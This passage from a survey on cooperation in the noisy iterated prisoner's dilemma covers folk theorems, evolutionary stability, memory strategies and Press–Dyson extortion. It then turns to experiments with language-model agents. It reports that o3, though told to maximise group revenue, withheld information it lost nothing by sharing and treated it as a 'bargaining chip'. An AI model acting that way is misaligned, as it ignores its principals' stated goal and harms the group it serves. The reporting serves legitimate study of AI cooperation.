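| GRIM | 0.56 | 2.22 | 1.32 |
| T2 | 0.74 | 2.70 | 2.66 |

T2 requires more patient players than GRIM does because its punishment is milder, but it earns twice as much in a game of about 100 rounds. A similar rule with only one round of punishment would not deter defection at any δ with these payoffs and this much noise.

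Noise can also make an otherwise sufficient punishment too weak. Fudenberg and colleagues found that at ε = 1/8, WSLS was not an equilibrium in the treatment with b/c = 2.5, although it would have been without noise. It was still an equilibrium when b/c was 4.

Mistakes also test whether players would want to carry out their threats. Without noise, TFT is a Nash equilibrium in a long enough game. But if one TFT player did defect, the other would do better to overlook it than to start a cycle of retaliation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A strategy pair is subgame perfect if each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history. TFT fails this test, which does no harm as long as nobody defects. With execution noise, every history can occur, so this weakness affects what players earn, and TFT is no longer an equilibrium in the noisy games of Fudenberg and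 colleagues. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* describes Robert Sugden's subgame-perfect variant of TFT, which uses the same idea of good standing as contrite TFT.

### The folk theorem when both players see the same moves

GRIM and T2 punish both players for a mistake that only one of them made. Players who can tell which of them made it can do better, and a general theorem describes what they can achieve.

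Folk theorems describe which average payoffs patient players can sustain in equilibrium. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved one for games in which players see a public outcome that depends on everyone's choices but does not fully reveal them. Under their conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than they could secure alone. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma at ε = 0.05, a player can secure about 1.15 points a round by always defecting, while two players who always intend to cooperate get about 2.95 each. So if δ is close enough to 1, there are equilibria with average payoffs very close to 2.95.

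The main condition is that public outcomes can help identify which player deviated. There must be choices from which a deviation by one player never produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a summary of the theorem, separates this from the requirement that each individual player's possible actions also be distinguishable from one another.

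Execution noise with visible moves meets both requirements. The public outcome is the pair of moves the players actually make. The table shows the probability of each pair, given the moves they intended, when ε = 0.05. Each pair lists Ann's move first.

| Intentions | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intend to cooperate | 90.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| Only Ann intends to defect | 4.75% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 4.75% |
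| Only Ben intends to defect | 4.75% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 4.75% |

Ben cannot tell from one defection whether Ann meant it, but the pattern when Ann deliberately defects is very different from the pattern when Ben does. Fudenberg and colleagues confirm that their noisy games satisfy the theorem's conditions. The patterns become more alike as ε rises, and at ε = 0.5 all twelve entries would be 25%, so the moves would carry no information about intentions.

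Suppose that Ann and Ben work on a joint project and can see only whether it succeeds. If shirking by either one lowers the chance of success by the same amount, a failure gives them no evidence about who shirked. They would have to punish both, for example by both defecting, which cuts their combined payoff from 6 points a round to 2. If they can see that Ann defected, Ben can punish her by defecting while she cooperates. Ann then gets 0 points and Ben gets 5, so their combined payoff falls by only 1 point. Contrite TFT punishes in this way, which helps explain why two contrite players come so close to the maximum payoff.

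The theorem is much less informative about a particular game of moderate length. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that no theorem explicitly describes the whole set of equilibrium outcomes in noisy games with a fixed δ, so they had to examine particular strategies one at a time.

### When the players see different signals

Perception errors leave the players without the common record that these equilibria rely on. Suppose Ann and Ben have planned to cooperate in the first round, and Ben sees a defection. He trusts that Ann followed the plan, so he concludes that he misread her move. Ann probably saw him cooperate, so if he punishes her, she will take it as an unprovoked defection. He would therefore rather ignore what he saw. But if Ben always ignores apparent defections, Ann can defect without being punished.

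This problem does not arise when both players see the same moves. Ben may be just as certain that Ann defected by accident, but Ann also saw the defection, so she expects his response and can adjust to it.

With private signals, each player's best move seems to depend on what they believe the other has seen, and those beliefs become more complicated every round. Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved this problem with strategies for which the best reply doesn't depend on these beliefs, as Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) explain in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. Each player randomises in proportions that leave the partner equally well off cooperating or defecting, so the partner doesn't need to guess what that player saw. Machines with only two states can play such strategies.

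Ely and Välimäki's folk theorem requires private signals that are almost perfectly accurate. Ely and colleagues report that Hitoshi Matsushima later extended it to signals that carry very little information, provided the two players' errors are independent. They also found that the prisoner's dilemma seems exceptional, because in most other games strategies of this kind cannot support a full folk theorem. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is delicate, since a player who is indifferent between two moves has no reason to randomise in exactly the proportions that the partner's incentives depend on.

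### Evolutionary stability without mistakes

In an equilibrium, no player has a reason to change strategy, but that doesn't explain how players came to use their strategies. Evolutionary models address that question. In these models, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse.

In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no strategy without randomisation is evolutionarily stable when players make no mistakes. They concluded that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves.

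The difficulty comes from strategies that behave identically as long as nobody defects. In a population of TFT players nobody does, so a few tit-for-two-tats players would score the same as everyone else and could become more common by chance. Suppose some players then arrive who defect in the first round and play TFT afterwards. When one of them meets a TFT player, the two take turns defecting and each averages 2.5 points a round. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate after a single defection, so both sides cooperate from then on and average about 3, which puts tit-for-two-tats ahead of TFT.

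The same kind of drift can end in defection. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how ALLC can spread among TFT players, since the two earn the same when nobody defects. Once ALLC is common enough, ALLD can invade by exploiting it. Similar two-step invasions can restore cooperation in defecting populations. In the paper's simulations, which did not limit the complexity of strategies, populations kept moving between high and low cooperation.

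### How mistakes make stability possible

When players make mistakes, every sequence of moves eventually occurs, so strategies that respond differently to a defection no longer earn exactly the same payoff. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a strategy without randomisation can then be evolutionarily stable. It must be the best response to itself after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake could produce. He found that both ALLD and a modified version of TFT have this property.

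If a few ALLC players enter a TFT population at ε = 0.05, they earn about 2.81 points a round in a long game, while TFT players average 2.25 with each other. The two strategies would tie without noise, so noise makes ordinary TFT even less stable. In a population of contrite TFT players, who average 2.90 with each other, ALLC earns only 2.82. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts retaliation without responding, so ALLC, which never retaliates, forgoes points it could safely gain. ALLC therefore cannot drift into the population and make it vulnerable to ALLD.

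Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, it may not last in real or simulated populations. García and van Veelen cite simulations by Kristian Lindgren in which cooperation rose and fell in cycles even though players occasionally made mistakes. A strategy that is stable against rare newcomers is less secure when several new strategies appear together or when chance makes one of them common.

### Why noise can favour efficient play

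In Boyd's result, both cooperation and defection can be stable. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin reached a stronger conclusion in 1990. They showed that when mistakes are very rare and players are extremely patient, the only evolutionarily stable strategies in the prisoner's dilemma are almost fully cooperative.

*Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (Maskin, 2009) illustrates the argument with a strategy called ALT. Two ALT players alternate between both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they average 2 points a round while the pattern holds, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Without mistakes, no newcomer can do better against them, because breaking the pattern reduces its payoff to about 1 point a round.

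Once mistakes are possible, a player will eventually break the pattern by accident. A newcomer could play exactly like ALT until then, but cooperate once in the round after the break, as a signal. If its partner cooperates in that same round, the newcomer cooperates from then on. Otherwise it defects forever, as ALT does. Against an ALT player, the newcomer loses one point by signalling, which makes no difference to its average over an endless game. Against another newcomer, it earns nearly 3 points a round after the break instead of 1, so newcomers spread.

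In *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, a summary of the 1990 paper, Bernergård (2010) explains the reasoning in two steps. Because players make mistakes, they sometimes have to go through the punishments their strategies threaten, so a harsh strategy loses ground to one that punishes more mildly. But mild punishments can't keep players in an inefficient pattern, because players lose little by trying something better, so only efficient play survives.

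The assumptions are restrictive. Strategies must have limited complexity, and players care only about their average payoff over an endless game. Mistakes are so rare that players first compare strategies as if there were none. They consider what happens after one mistake only if strategies tie. Maskin reports that he and Fudenberg later extended the results to small but positive rates of error and discounting.

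Which strategy is stable also depends on the payoffs. Maskin gives WSLS as an example of a stable strategy when T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. When these payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, WSLS is too easy to exploit, so cooperation would require a different strategy. Stability does not guarantee efficiency in every game. Maskin constructs one in which a stable strategy gives each player 2 points, although the best outcomes total 5. Punishment in that game gives one player 4 points and the other 1, which is already efficient, so newcomers have no inefficiency to eliminate.

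Boyd's finding that ALLD is stable is compatible with this theorem because the two results treat the initial loss from cooperating differently. If some TFT players enter a population of defectors and there is no noise, each loses 1 point in its first round against a defector but earns 2 points more per round with another TFT player than defectors earn with one another. TFT outscores ALLD once its share of the population exceeds 1/(2n − 3), where n is the expected number of rounds. That share is 7.7% for eight rounds and 0.5% for 100. If the expected length is finite, a small enough group of TFT players fails, so ALLD is stable against it. In the limit of infinite patience, the initial loss no longer matters, and even a tiny group can succeed.

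### Cooperation as one equilibrium among many

For any δ below 1, permanent defection is an equilibrium with or without noise. If Ben is going to defect whatever Ann does, she can only lose by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the game is noiseless and the players are sufficiently patient, an equilibrium exists for every rate of mutual cooperation from 0 to 100%. Maskin calls the theory "practically unfalsifiable" for this reason.

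Noise can also make cooperation riskier to attempt, and so make the cooperative equilibrium harder to reach, without eliminating it. Suppose Ann has to choose between GRIM and ALLD in a game with δ = 7/8, and doesn't know which of the two Ben will play. Without noise, GRIM is the better choice if she thinks there is at least an 8% chance that Ben will also play GRIM. That threshold rises to 17% at ε = 0.05 and 31% at ε = 0.1, though GRIM is an equilibrium at all three noise levels.

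Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed a criterion based on this risk, which Fudenberg and colleagues applied to their noisy games. Players should tend to cooperate when TFT does better than ALLD against a partner equally likely to use either. At a noise level of 1/8, the treatments with b/c = 2.5 and b/c = 4 met this criterion. The treatment with b/c = 2 did not, even though it had cooperative equilibria.

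The folk theorems leave out this uncertainty because they assume players already know each other's strategies and can work out the best reply after any history. They show which outcomes patient and capable players could sustain, but not that such players would choose to cooperate.

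## What it means for an agent to be more capable

Real agents differ in how they fall short of the ideal players in the folk theorems. One may lose track of earlier rounds, while another remembers every move but miscalculates how much a defection will reduce its future payoffs. Two studies can therefore rank agents by capability, reach opposite conclusions about cooperation, and both be right, because they measured different abilities.

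### Ability and choice

An agent's moves alone don't show whether it was unable to cooperate or chose not to. A researcher can separate the two by running the game twice. In the first run, the researcher instructs the agent to play a fixed rule, such as win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), and measures its capability by counting its departures from the rule. In the second run, the agent plays as it likes, which shows its disposition. Two agents that follow the rule perfectly in the first run may still behave very differently in the second.

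A model's disposition to cooperate also depends on the setting. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models in ten cooperation games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 19.9% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model cooperated 100% of the time. Affonso's figure averages over several games and many opponents, so the two results don't conflict, but neither shows how cooperative the model is in general. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing the size of the payoff numbers in the prompt altered how much models cooperated, although the incentives stayed the same.

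### Comparing one model with another

The broadest measures of capability come from outside the game. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's Elo rating, and a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. A high rating shows that people like a model's answers to many kinds of request, but they may like the tone or layout as much as the reasoning. Benchmarks of mathematics or coding problems score answers for correctness instead, but they may test skills that the game doesn't need. For a more direct test, researchers could describe a partner's strategy to each model and ask for the best reply. They could then check whether scores on this test predict cooperation better than the general rating does.

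Model size, the number of adjustable values in the network, affects how much a model can learn. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that in GovSim, a simulation where agents share a resource, smaller models often used too much for the resource to last. That could be poor planning rather than greed. Commercial models of different sizes usually differ in their training too, so isolating the effect of size would require training several sizes on the same data by the same method, then giving them all the same partners.

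It is easy to overlook the partners. In Affonso's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and its cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 only 39.8%. But Opus played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also played other language models. Opus was responding to a cooperative move about 72% of the time, and Haiku only 50%. Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of cases after a partner's cooperation and in 5.1% after a defection. With partners as cooperative as Opus's, those rates would raise its overall cooperation by about 14 points, closing nearly half the gap. (Some of the difference in partners is the models' own doing, since a strategy like TFT cooperates more with a player who cooperates.)

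A new generation of models usually differs from the last in size, data and training at once. Affonso found that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, so a model's release date is a poor measure of its capability. To find what caused these shifts, a company would have to change one part of the training at a time and repeat the same games after each change.

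### Varying one ability within a model

Some models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can switch this on or off. Comparing the two settings is better controlled than most comparisons, because the underlying model can stay the same. Published comparisons don't always keep it the same. For example, one of Affonso's three pairs is DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, and R1 had further training.

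The results so far are mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found less cooperation among reasoning models in public goods games, where each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In Affonso's games, turning on reasoning changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by half a percentage point. A better experiment would increase reasoning in steps and measure how accurately the model finds best replies. If cooperation changed while accuracy didn't, the extra reasoning would have affected the model's disposition rather than its skill.

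The amount of history an agent can use is also easy to vary. *The Memory Curse* gave models between 0 and 80 past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 99.1% of the time when given one past round and 25.3% when given 80, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time at both lengths.

A longer history contains more information, but it also lengthens the prompt and can include more old defections to react to. With execution noise, some of those defections would be accidents. At ε = 0.05, a partner that never intends to defect will still defect about four times in 80 rounds. If a model does worse with a longer history, it can be hard to tell whether it is retaliating for old defections or failing to keep track of a long prompt. An experiment could help distinguish the two by using irrelevant text to keep the prompt at a constant length and by asking the model what happened in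 particular rounds.

### Measuring ability from play

Average payoff against a fixed set of opponents measures success in the game, but the ranking of agents depends on the opponents. If some opponents play ALLC and the rest play TFT, with ε = 0.05 and a very long game, ALLD averages 4.70 points a round against ALLC and 1.33 against TFT, while TFT averages 3.04 and 2.25. ALLD therefore scores higher than TFT whenever more than about 36% of the opponents play ALLC, even though defecting every time takes no skill.

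Researchers could instead compare an agent's payoff against each opponent with the highest payoff anyone could earn against that opponent. This would measure how well the agent adapts, but not how much it cooperates, because the best reply to ALLC, which always cooperates, is to exploit it. To measure cooperation, researchers would also have to report the opponents' payoffs.

Reliability in carrying out a chosen move has the closest connection to the noisy game. Let e be the probability that the agent itself slips and makes the move it didn't choose. If the environment then flips moves independently with probability ε, the visible move is wrong with probability

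e(1 − ε) + ε(1 − e).

When ε = 0.1, an agent with e = 0.05 makes the wrong move 14% of the time, compared with 10% for a perfectly reliable agent. When ε = 0.01, the rates are 5.9% and 1%, so improving an agent's own reliability reduces wrong moves by a much larger proportion when there is little outside noise.

The instructed run described earlier would isolate e, since any departure from a fixed rule is a slip. If agents choose their own strategies, slips are harder to count because random forgiveness can look like a slip. Affonso excluded replies that contained no recognisable move (fewer than 1% of the total), so the cooperation rates don't reflect those failures.

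### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tried to separate inability to cooperate from unwillingness in a setting where an agent loses nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same language model work in an imaginary company for twenty rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

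The sender keeps its own copy of a piece and pays nothing to send it. Only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 reward, but every agent is prompted to maximise the group's total revenue. A selfish agent would therefore be indifferent between helping and not helping, while an agent that followed its instructions would always help.

A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by requesting every missing piece, sending whatever others asked for and submitting tasks promptly. Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times and measured its output as a percentage of that figure. They then tested two versions in which half of the exchange was automated. In one, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided whether to send what they held. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests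 and submit tasks. They also searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting their own tasks first.

| Model | Output in normal play | With requests automated | With sending automated | Notes with such phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
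| DeepSeek R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

The correlation between output in normal play and Chatbot Arena rating was 0.16, with p = 0.71. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong 71% of the time. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

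With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data fit a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Only a correlation stronger than about ±0.71 would be statistically significant, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 roughly one time in four. The models also aren't independent examples, since four come from OpenAI and two from Google. Even a precise correlation would not isolate cooperation, because output in normal play depends on both willingness to help and skill at requesting and submitting.

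The gap between o3 and o3-mini doesn't depend on the correlation, and it persisted when Yadav and colleagues changed the game to 10 or 30 rounds or doubled the number of agents. This gap shows that a stronger model can produce less in a cooperative task, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Unwilling or unable?

Yadav and colleagues treat low output as a sign of unwillingness when requests are automated, and of inability when sending is automated. On this reading, Gemini 2.5 Flash is willing to share but bad at asking for what it needs, while o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are capable but unwilling. In a plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, they write that many of the models refused to help.

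The evidence for this is good for o3. In its notes, o3 often treated information as something to trade, and it once described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, whereas step-by-step instructions raised it by only 83%. Even with the bonus, o3 completed about 100 tasks, roughly as many as o3-mini completed without it.

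The evidence that o3-mini refused to share is much weaker. Automating its requests should only have saved it work, but its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. Agents still had to submit their own tasks in this version, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it held every piece, compared with 95% in normal play. It left those tasks unfinished rather than refusing to share, perhaps because the large number of automatic requests distracted it. In normal play it sent about 95 truthful replies for every 100 requests, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding, even though the runs behind that count averaged only 27 tasks.

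The effects of the remedies also fit the labels poorly. Both o3-mini and GPT-5-mini gained more from step-by-step instructions than from the bonus, which is surprising if unwillingness was their main problem. Hiding other agents' earnings helped o3-mini most, raising its output by 29%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing those earnings had encouraged rivalry. But the same change also removed public system messages and the agent's earlier notes from the prompt, so the gain may have come from the shorter prompt.

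An agent in this experiment gains nothing by withholding information, so the experiment is not a prisoner's dilemma. A model that shares freely here might still defect when defecting would benefit it. The experiment also has no execution noise. Messages arrive as written, and no requested piece goes missing by accident, so the agents never have to decide whether to forgive what looks like a refusal. All ten agents are copies of one model, so the results don't show how a more capable agent would treat a weaker one.

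### Skills that serve both cooperation and harm

Even an accurate measure of an agent's capability would not be enough to predict how the agent will use that capability. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that many skills useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion, which it defines as getting something from others through threats or force. Understanding another agent makes it easier to find an agreement that suits both sides, but also to find that agent's weaknesses. Similarly, the ability to make credible promises also lets an agent make credible threats.

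They also ask whether some skills, which could be called differential capabilities, help cooperation disproportionately. One candidate is cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody, because an agent can ignore them if listening doesn't help it. Another is a contract that binds several parties, rather than a commitment that one party makes alone.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial overall. Part of their argument is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train may end up evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They say this argument works best when coercion only transfers wealth. Exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma does more damage, since the partner loses 3 points when the exploiter gains 2,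 and the losses don't cancel out when both players defect. The argument is also less reassuring when only one player has become more capable.

In a noisy game, recognising its own slips mainly helps an agent cooperate, while predicting whether a partner will forgive can help it either cooperate or cheat. Greater reliability makes an agent more consistent, whether it intends to cooperate or defect.

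## What memory and computation add: repair, detection and exploitation

Theorists usually define capability more narrowly than people who test language models do. They give a player a longer memory, more internal states or a better way of learning, and work out what it gains. Memory is the number of past rounds that a strategy can depend on. Internal states are the states of a finite automaton, a machine in which each state prescribes a move and the partner's move determines the next state. TFT needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A strategy that keeps an exact count of its partner's defections needs more and more states as the game goes on.

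### Telling accidents from cheating

A long record of moves can reveal much more about a partner's intentions than a single defection can. If Ben always intends to cooperate, noise will still turn a known share of his moves into defections, so Ann can compare the defections she sees with the number expected from noise alone. Hutter built a strategy called Longterm TFT around this comparison.

Suppose Ann uses it. She considers only Ben's responses to her own cooperative moves, because a defection that follows one of her defections may be fair retaliation. Let N be the number of times she has actually cooperated, and D the number of times Ben defected in the next round. If Ben always intends to reward cooperation, D will average εN, with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)N). Ann calculates

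z = (D − εN) / √(ε(1 − ε)N),

which measures how far Ben's record is above the expected number of accidents. (If the denominator is below 1, she uses 1.) She plays ordinary TFT until N reaches 5. After that she cooperates whatever Ben did last, as long as z stays below 2, and goes back to TFT when it doesn't.

If ε = 0.1 and Ben visibly defects 20% of the time, he defects 10 percentage points more often than noise alone would produce. Over N observations, the expected excess is 0.1N defections and the standard deviation under noise alone is 0.3√N, so z averages √N/3, which reaches 2 when N = 36. If Ben adds only 5 points, z averages √N/6 and Ann needs 144 observations. Halving the excess quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. The table gives the same calculation for other noise levels.

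| Ben's extra visible defections | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 | 20 | 36 | 64 |
| 5 points | 40 | 76 | 144 | 256 |
| 2 points | 100 | 475 | 900 | 1,600 |

These numbers count Ann's cooperative moves, so 36 observations take about 40 rounds when noise flips a tenth of her moves. They are also averages, and after 36 observations the test has a little over a 40% chance of catching a partner who adds 10 points and about a 2.4% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest one. A false alarm does limited damage because Ann only returns to TFT and an honest partner's z soon falls again.

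Detection therefore takes a long game. With δ = 7/8, only about one game in 180 lasts 40 rounds, so in most games Ann would never have enough evidence to tell a careful cheat from an unlucky cooperator.

If Ben knows the rule, he can still cheat a little without being caught. At ε = 0.1 he can add about 0.6√N defections before z reaches 2, which is six over Ann's first 100 cooperative moves but only 60 over her first 10,000. The rate at which he can defect without being caught therefore falls towards zero, whereas GTFT forgives the same share of defections however long the game lasts.

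In a long game at ε = 0.05, two Longterm TFT players average about 2.95 points each, as much as two unconditional cooperators. According to Hutter, the best reply to Longterm TFT is ordinary TFT, which retaliates against Longterm TFT's accidents while Longterm TFT forgives TFT's. At this noise level, TFT earns about 3.04 points and Longterm TFT about 2.81. Longterm TFT also has to know ε or estimate it by comparing its intended moves with its actual ones, which it can do only if it can see its own slips.

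### Keeping a running balance

*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Juan Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule in which a player counts each side's visible defections and cooperates unless the partner's count exceeds its own by more than a fixed tolerance. The player doesn't need to estimate the noise or know who made an error.

Suppose Ann and Ben both use this rule with a tolerance of 1, and Ann slips. She is now one defection ahead, which Ben tolerates, so both go on cooperating. If Ben slips next, the balance returns to zero. If Ann slips again before he does, she is two ahead and Ben defects once. Ann doesn't retaliate, because by her count she is still ahead. In a very long game at ε = 0.05, two such players intend to cooperate in 98.3% of rounds, compared with 95.5% for contrite TFT and 91.7% for GTFT with g = 1/3.

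The rule is also hard to exploit. If Ben has defected more often than Ann, he leads by 5 points for each extra defection, so without noise he can get at most 10 points ahead, however long the game lasts. Noise lets the gap grow larger at times, but the average payoffs still end up almost equal, so Ben can raise his own average only by cooperating, which raises Ann's too. Perception errors would be a serious problem, though, because each player could come to believe that the other was ahead.

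### Remembering the order of moves

A player can also use memory to coordinate its recovery with its partner. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) sets three requirements for a strategy: it should continue mutual cooperation, recover from errors within a few rounds, and punish a partner who defects alone. The paper proves that only all-or-none strategies meet all three. These strategies cooperate only if, in each of the last k rounds, both players made the same move. With k = 1 this is WSLS. With k = 2, a lone defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players return to cooperation.

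When errors are rare and the game is endless, such a strategy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if

k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is exactly 1. WSLS is therefore on the boundary, which explains why it does badly against ALLD. One more round of memory removes this weakness. At ε = 0.05, ALLD earns 2.29 points a round against the version with k = 2, while that version earns 2.62 against a copy of itself. But execution errors also trigger the longer punishment, so intended cooperation falls from 90.5% to 82%.

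Hilbe and colleagues mostly studied games where a cooperator gives up c and the partner gains b. In these games, the condition becomes b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k, so longer memory lets players sustain cooperation when its benefits are smaller. They checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, with an error rate of 0.01. Eleven were equilibria with almost full cooperation, each equivalent to an all-or-none strategy or a delayed version of one. There were many other equilibria, including 15 based on mutual defection. In their evolutionary simulations, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5 if players remembered two rounds, while players who remembered one round needed a ratio above 2 to cooperate much.

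More memory helped players who remembered when each side had cooperated, but it made little difference if they remembered only how often each side had done so in the last few rounds. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) derives a condition that helps explain this for strategies that count only the partner's moves. To deter cheating, a player who remembers n rounds must lower its chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each defection it remembers.

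For example, when b/c = 2, a player who remembers four rounds must lower its chance of cooperating by 12.5 percentage points for each remembered defection, while a player who remembers one round must lower it by 50 points. The total expected punishment is the same because the first player remembers each defection for four rounds. At their most generous, two such players intend to cooperate in 95.5% of rounds at ε = 0.05, however many rounds they remember. Cumulative reciprocity is not bound by this limit because it also counts its own defections and keeps count over the whole game. In simulations, Glynatsi and colleagues also found that longer memory tended to promote cooperation, most strongly when players used the exact sequence of moves.

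### How extortion works

So far, extra memory has mostly protected cooperation. But a player who knows how its partner will adapt can also use that knowledge to take more than an equal share, and this needs only one round of memory. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. The extortionate kind enforces

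Ann's payoff − P = χ (Ben's payoff − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, Ann gains 3 points above the mutual defection payoff for every point that Ben gains.

Ann can guarantee this alone by choosing how likely she is to cooperate after each round. Her move in that round can be subtracted from this probability, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because otherwise her cooperation rate would rise or fall without limit. Ann chooses her probabilities so that each difference is proportional to her own points above P minus three times Ben's points above P. That quantity must then also average zero, so on average her points above P are three times Ben's.

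The table shows the strategy that Press and Dyson give for χ = 3. Each pair lists Ann's move first, and the change shown in the fifth column is the value in the fourth column divided by 26.

| Last round | Ann's points above 1 | Ben's points above 1 | Ann's minus 3 × Ben's | Change from Ann's last move | Probability that Ann cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −0.154 | 0.846 |
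| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | +0.269 | 0.269 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ben always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and Ann 3.73, because she cooperates in only 64% of rounds. Ben's best reply is to cooperate fully, even though Ann then gets almost twice as much as he does. Measuring only Ben's cooperation would make the relationship look ideal.

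A better learner may be easier to exploit in this way. In a numerical experiment, Press and Dyson fixed Ann's strategy at χ = 5 and let Ben improve his own payoff in small steps. In all ten runs they plotted, Ann ended up with her maximum of 3.94 points and Ben with 1.59. They contrast this kind of learner with a player who has a theory of mind and so realises that Ann can change her strategy in response to him. Such a player might refuse to cooperate, lowering both payoffs, in the hope that Ann will settle for less. But if Ann has committed to her strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing lowers his payoff without getting him a better deal.

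### What longer memory cannot do

Press and Dyson proved that Ben can't escape by remembering more than Ann does. Suppose Ann's strategy depends only on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the last round. However complicated Ben's strategy is, he cooperates with some average frequency after each outcome. Replacing him with a memory-one player who cooperates with those same four frequencies would leave both players' long-run payoffs unchanged.

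By this theorem, if Ann has one round of memory and never changes her strategy, Ben has a best reply that also needs only one round of memory. But to find that reply, Ben needs a record of many rounds to estimate how Ann responds to each outcome, just as Ann needed 36 observations to detect a cheat. The theorem doesn't apply when both players have longer memories. Two players using the all-or-none strategy with k = 2 can sustain cooperation at benefit-to-cost ratios where WSLS fails, because each responds to what happened two rounds ago.

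Having more strategies to choose from may leave a player worse off. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of learners who tried random new strategies and tended to keep those with higher payoffs. Memory-one learners could use any memory-one strategy, while reactive learners could respond only to the partner's last move. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, two memory-one learners averaged 0.135 each, and two reactive learners averaged 0.114. When the two types met, the reactive learner got 0.142 and the memory-one learner 0.091.

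Choosing how much to remember was then itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each learner did better with the simpler set of strategies whatever the other used, but both did better if both used the richer set. The researchers suggest that a player with fewer strategies to explore discovers defection sooner. This incentive to simplify disappeared when they lowered the cost to 0.2, because two memory-one learners then averaged 0.478 each, while a reactive learner facing a memory-one learner got only 0.402. Reactive learners still outscored their memory-one partners in direct matches.

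### Extortion with noise and in changing populations

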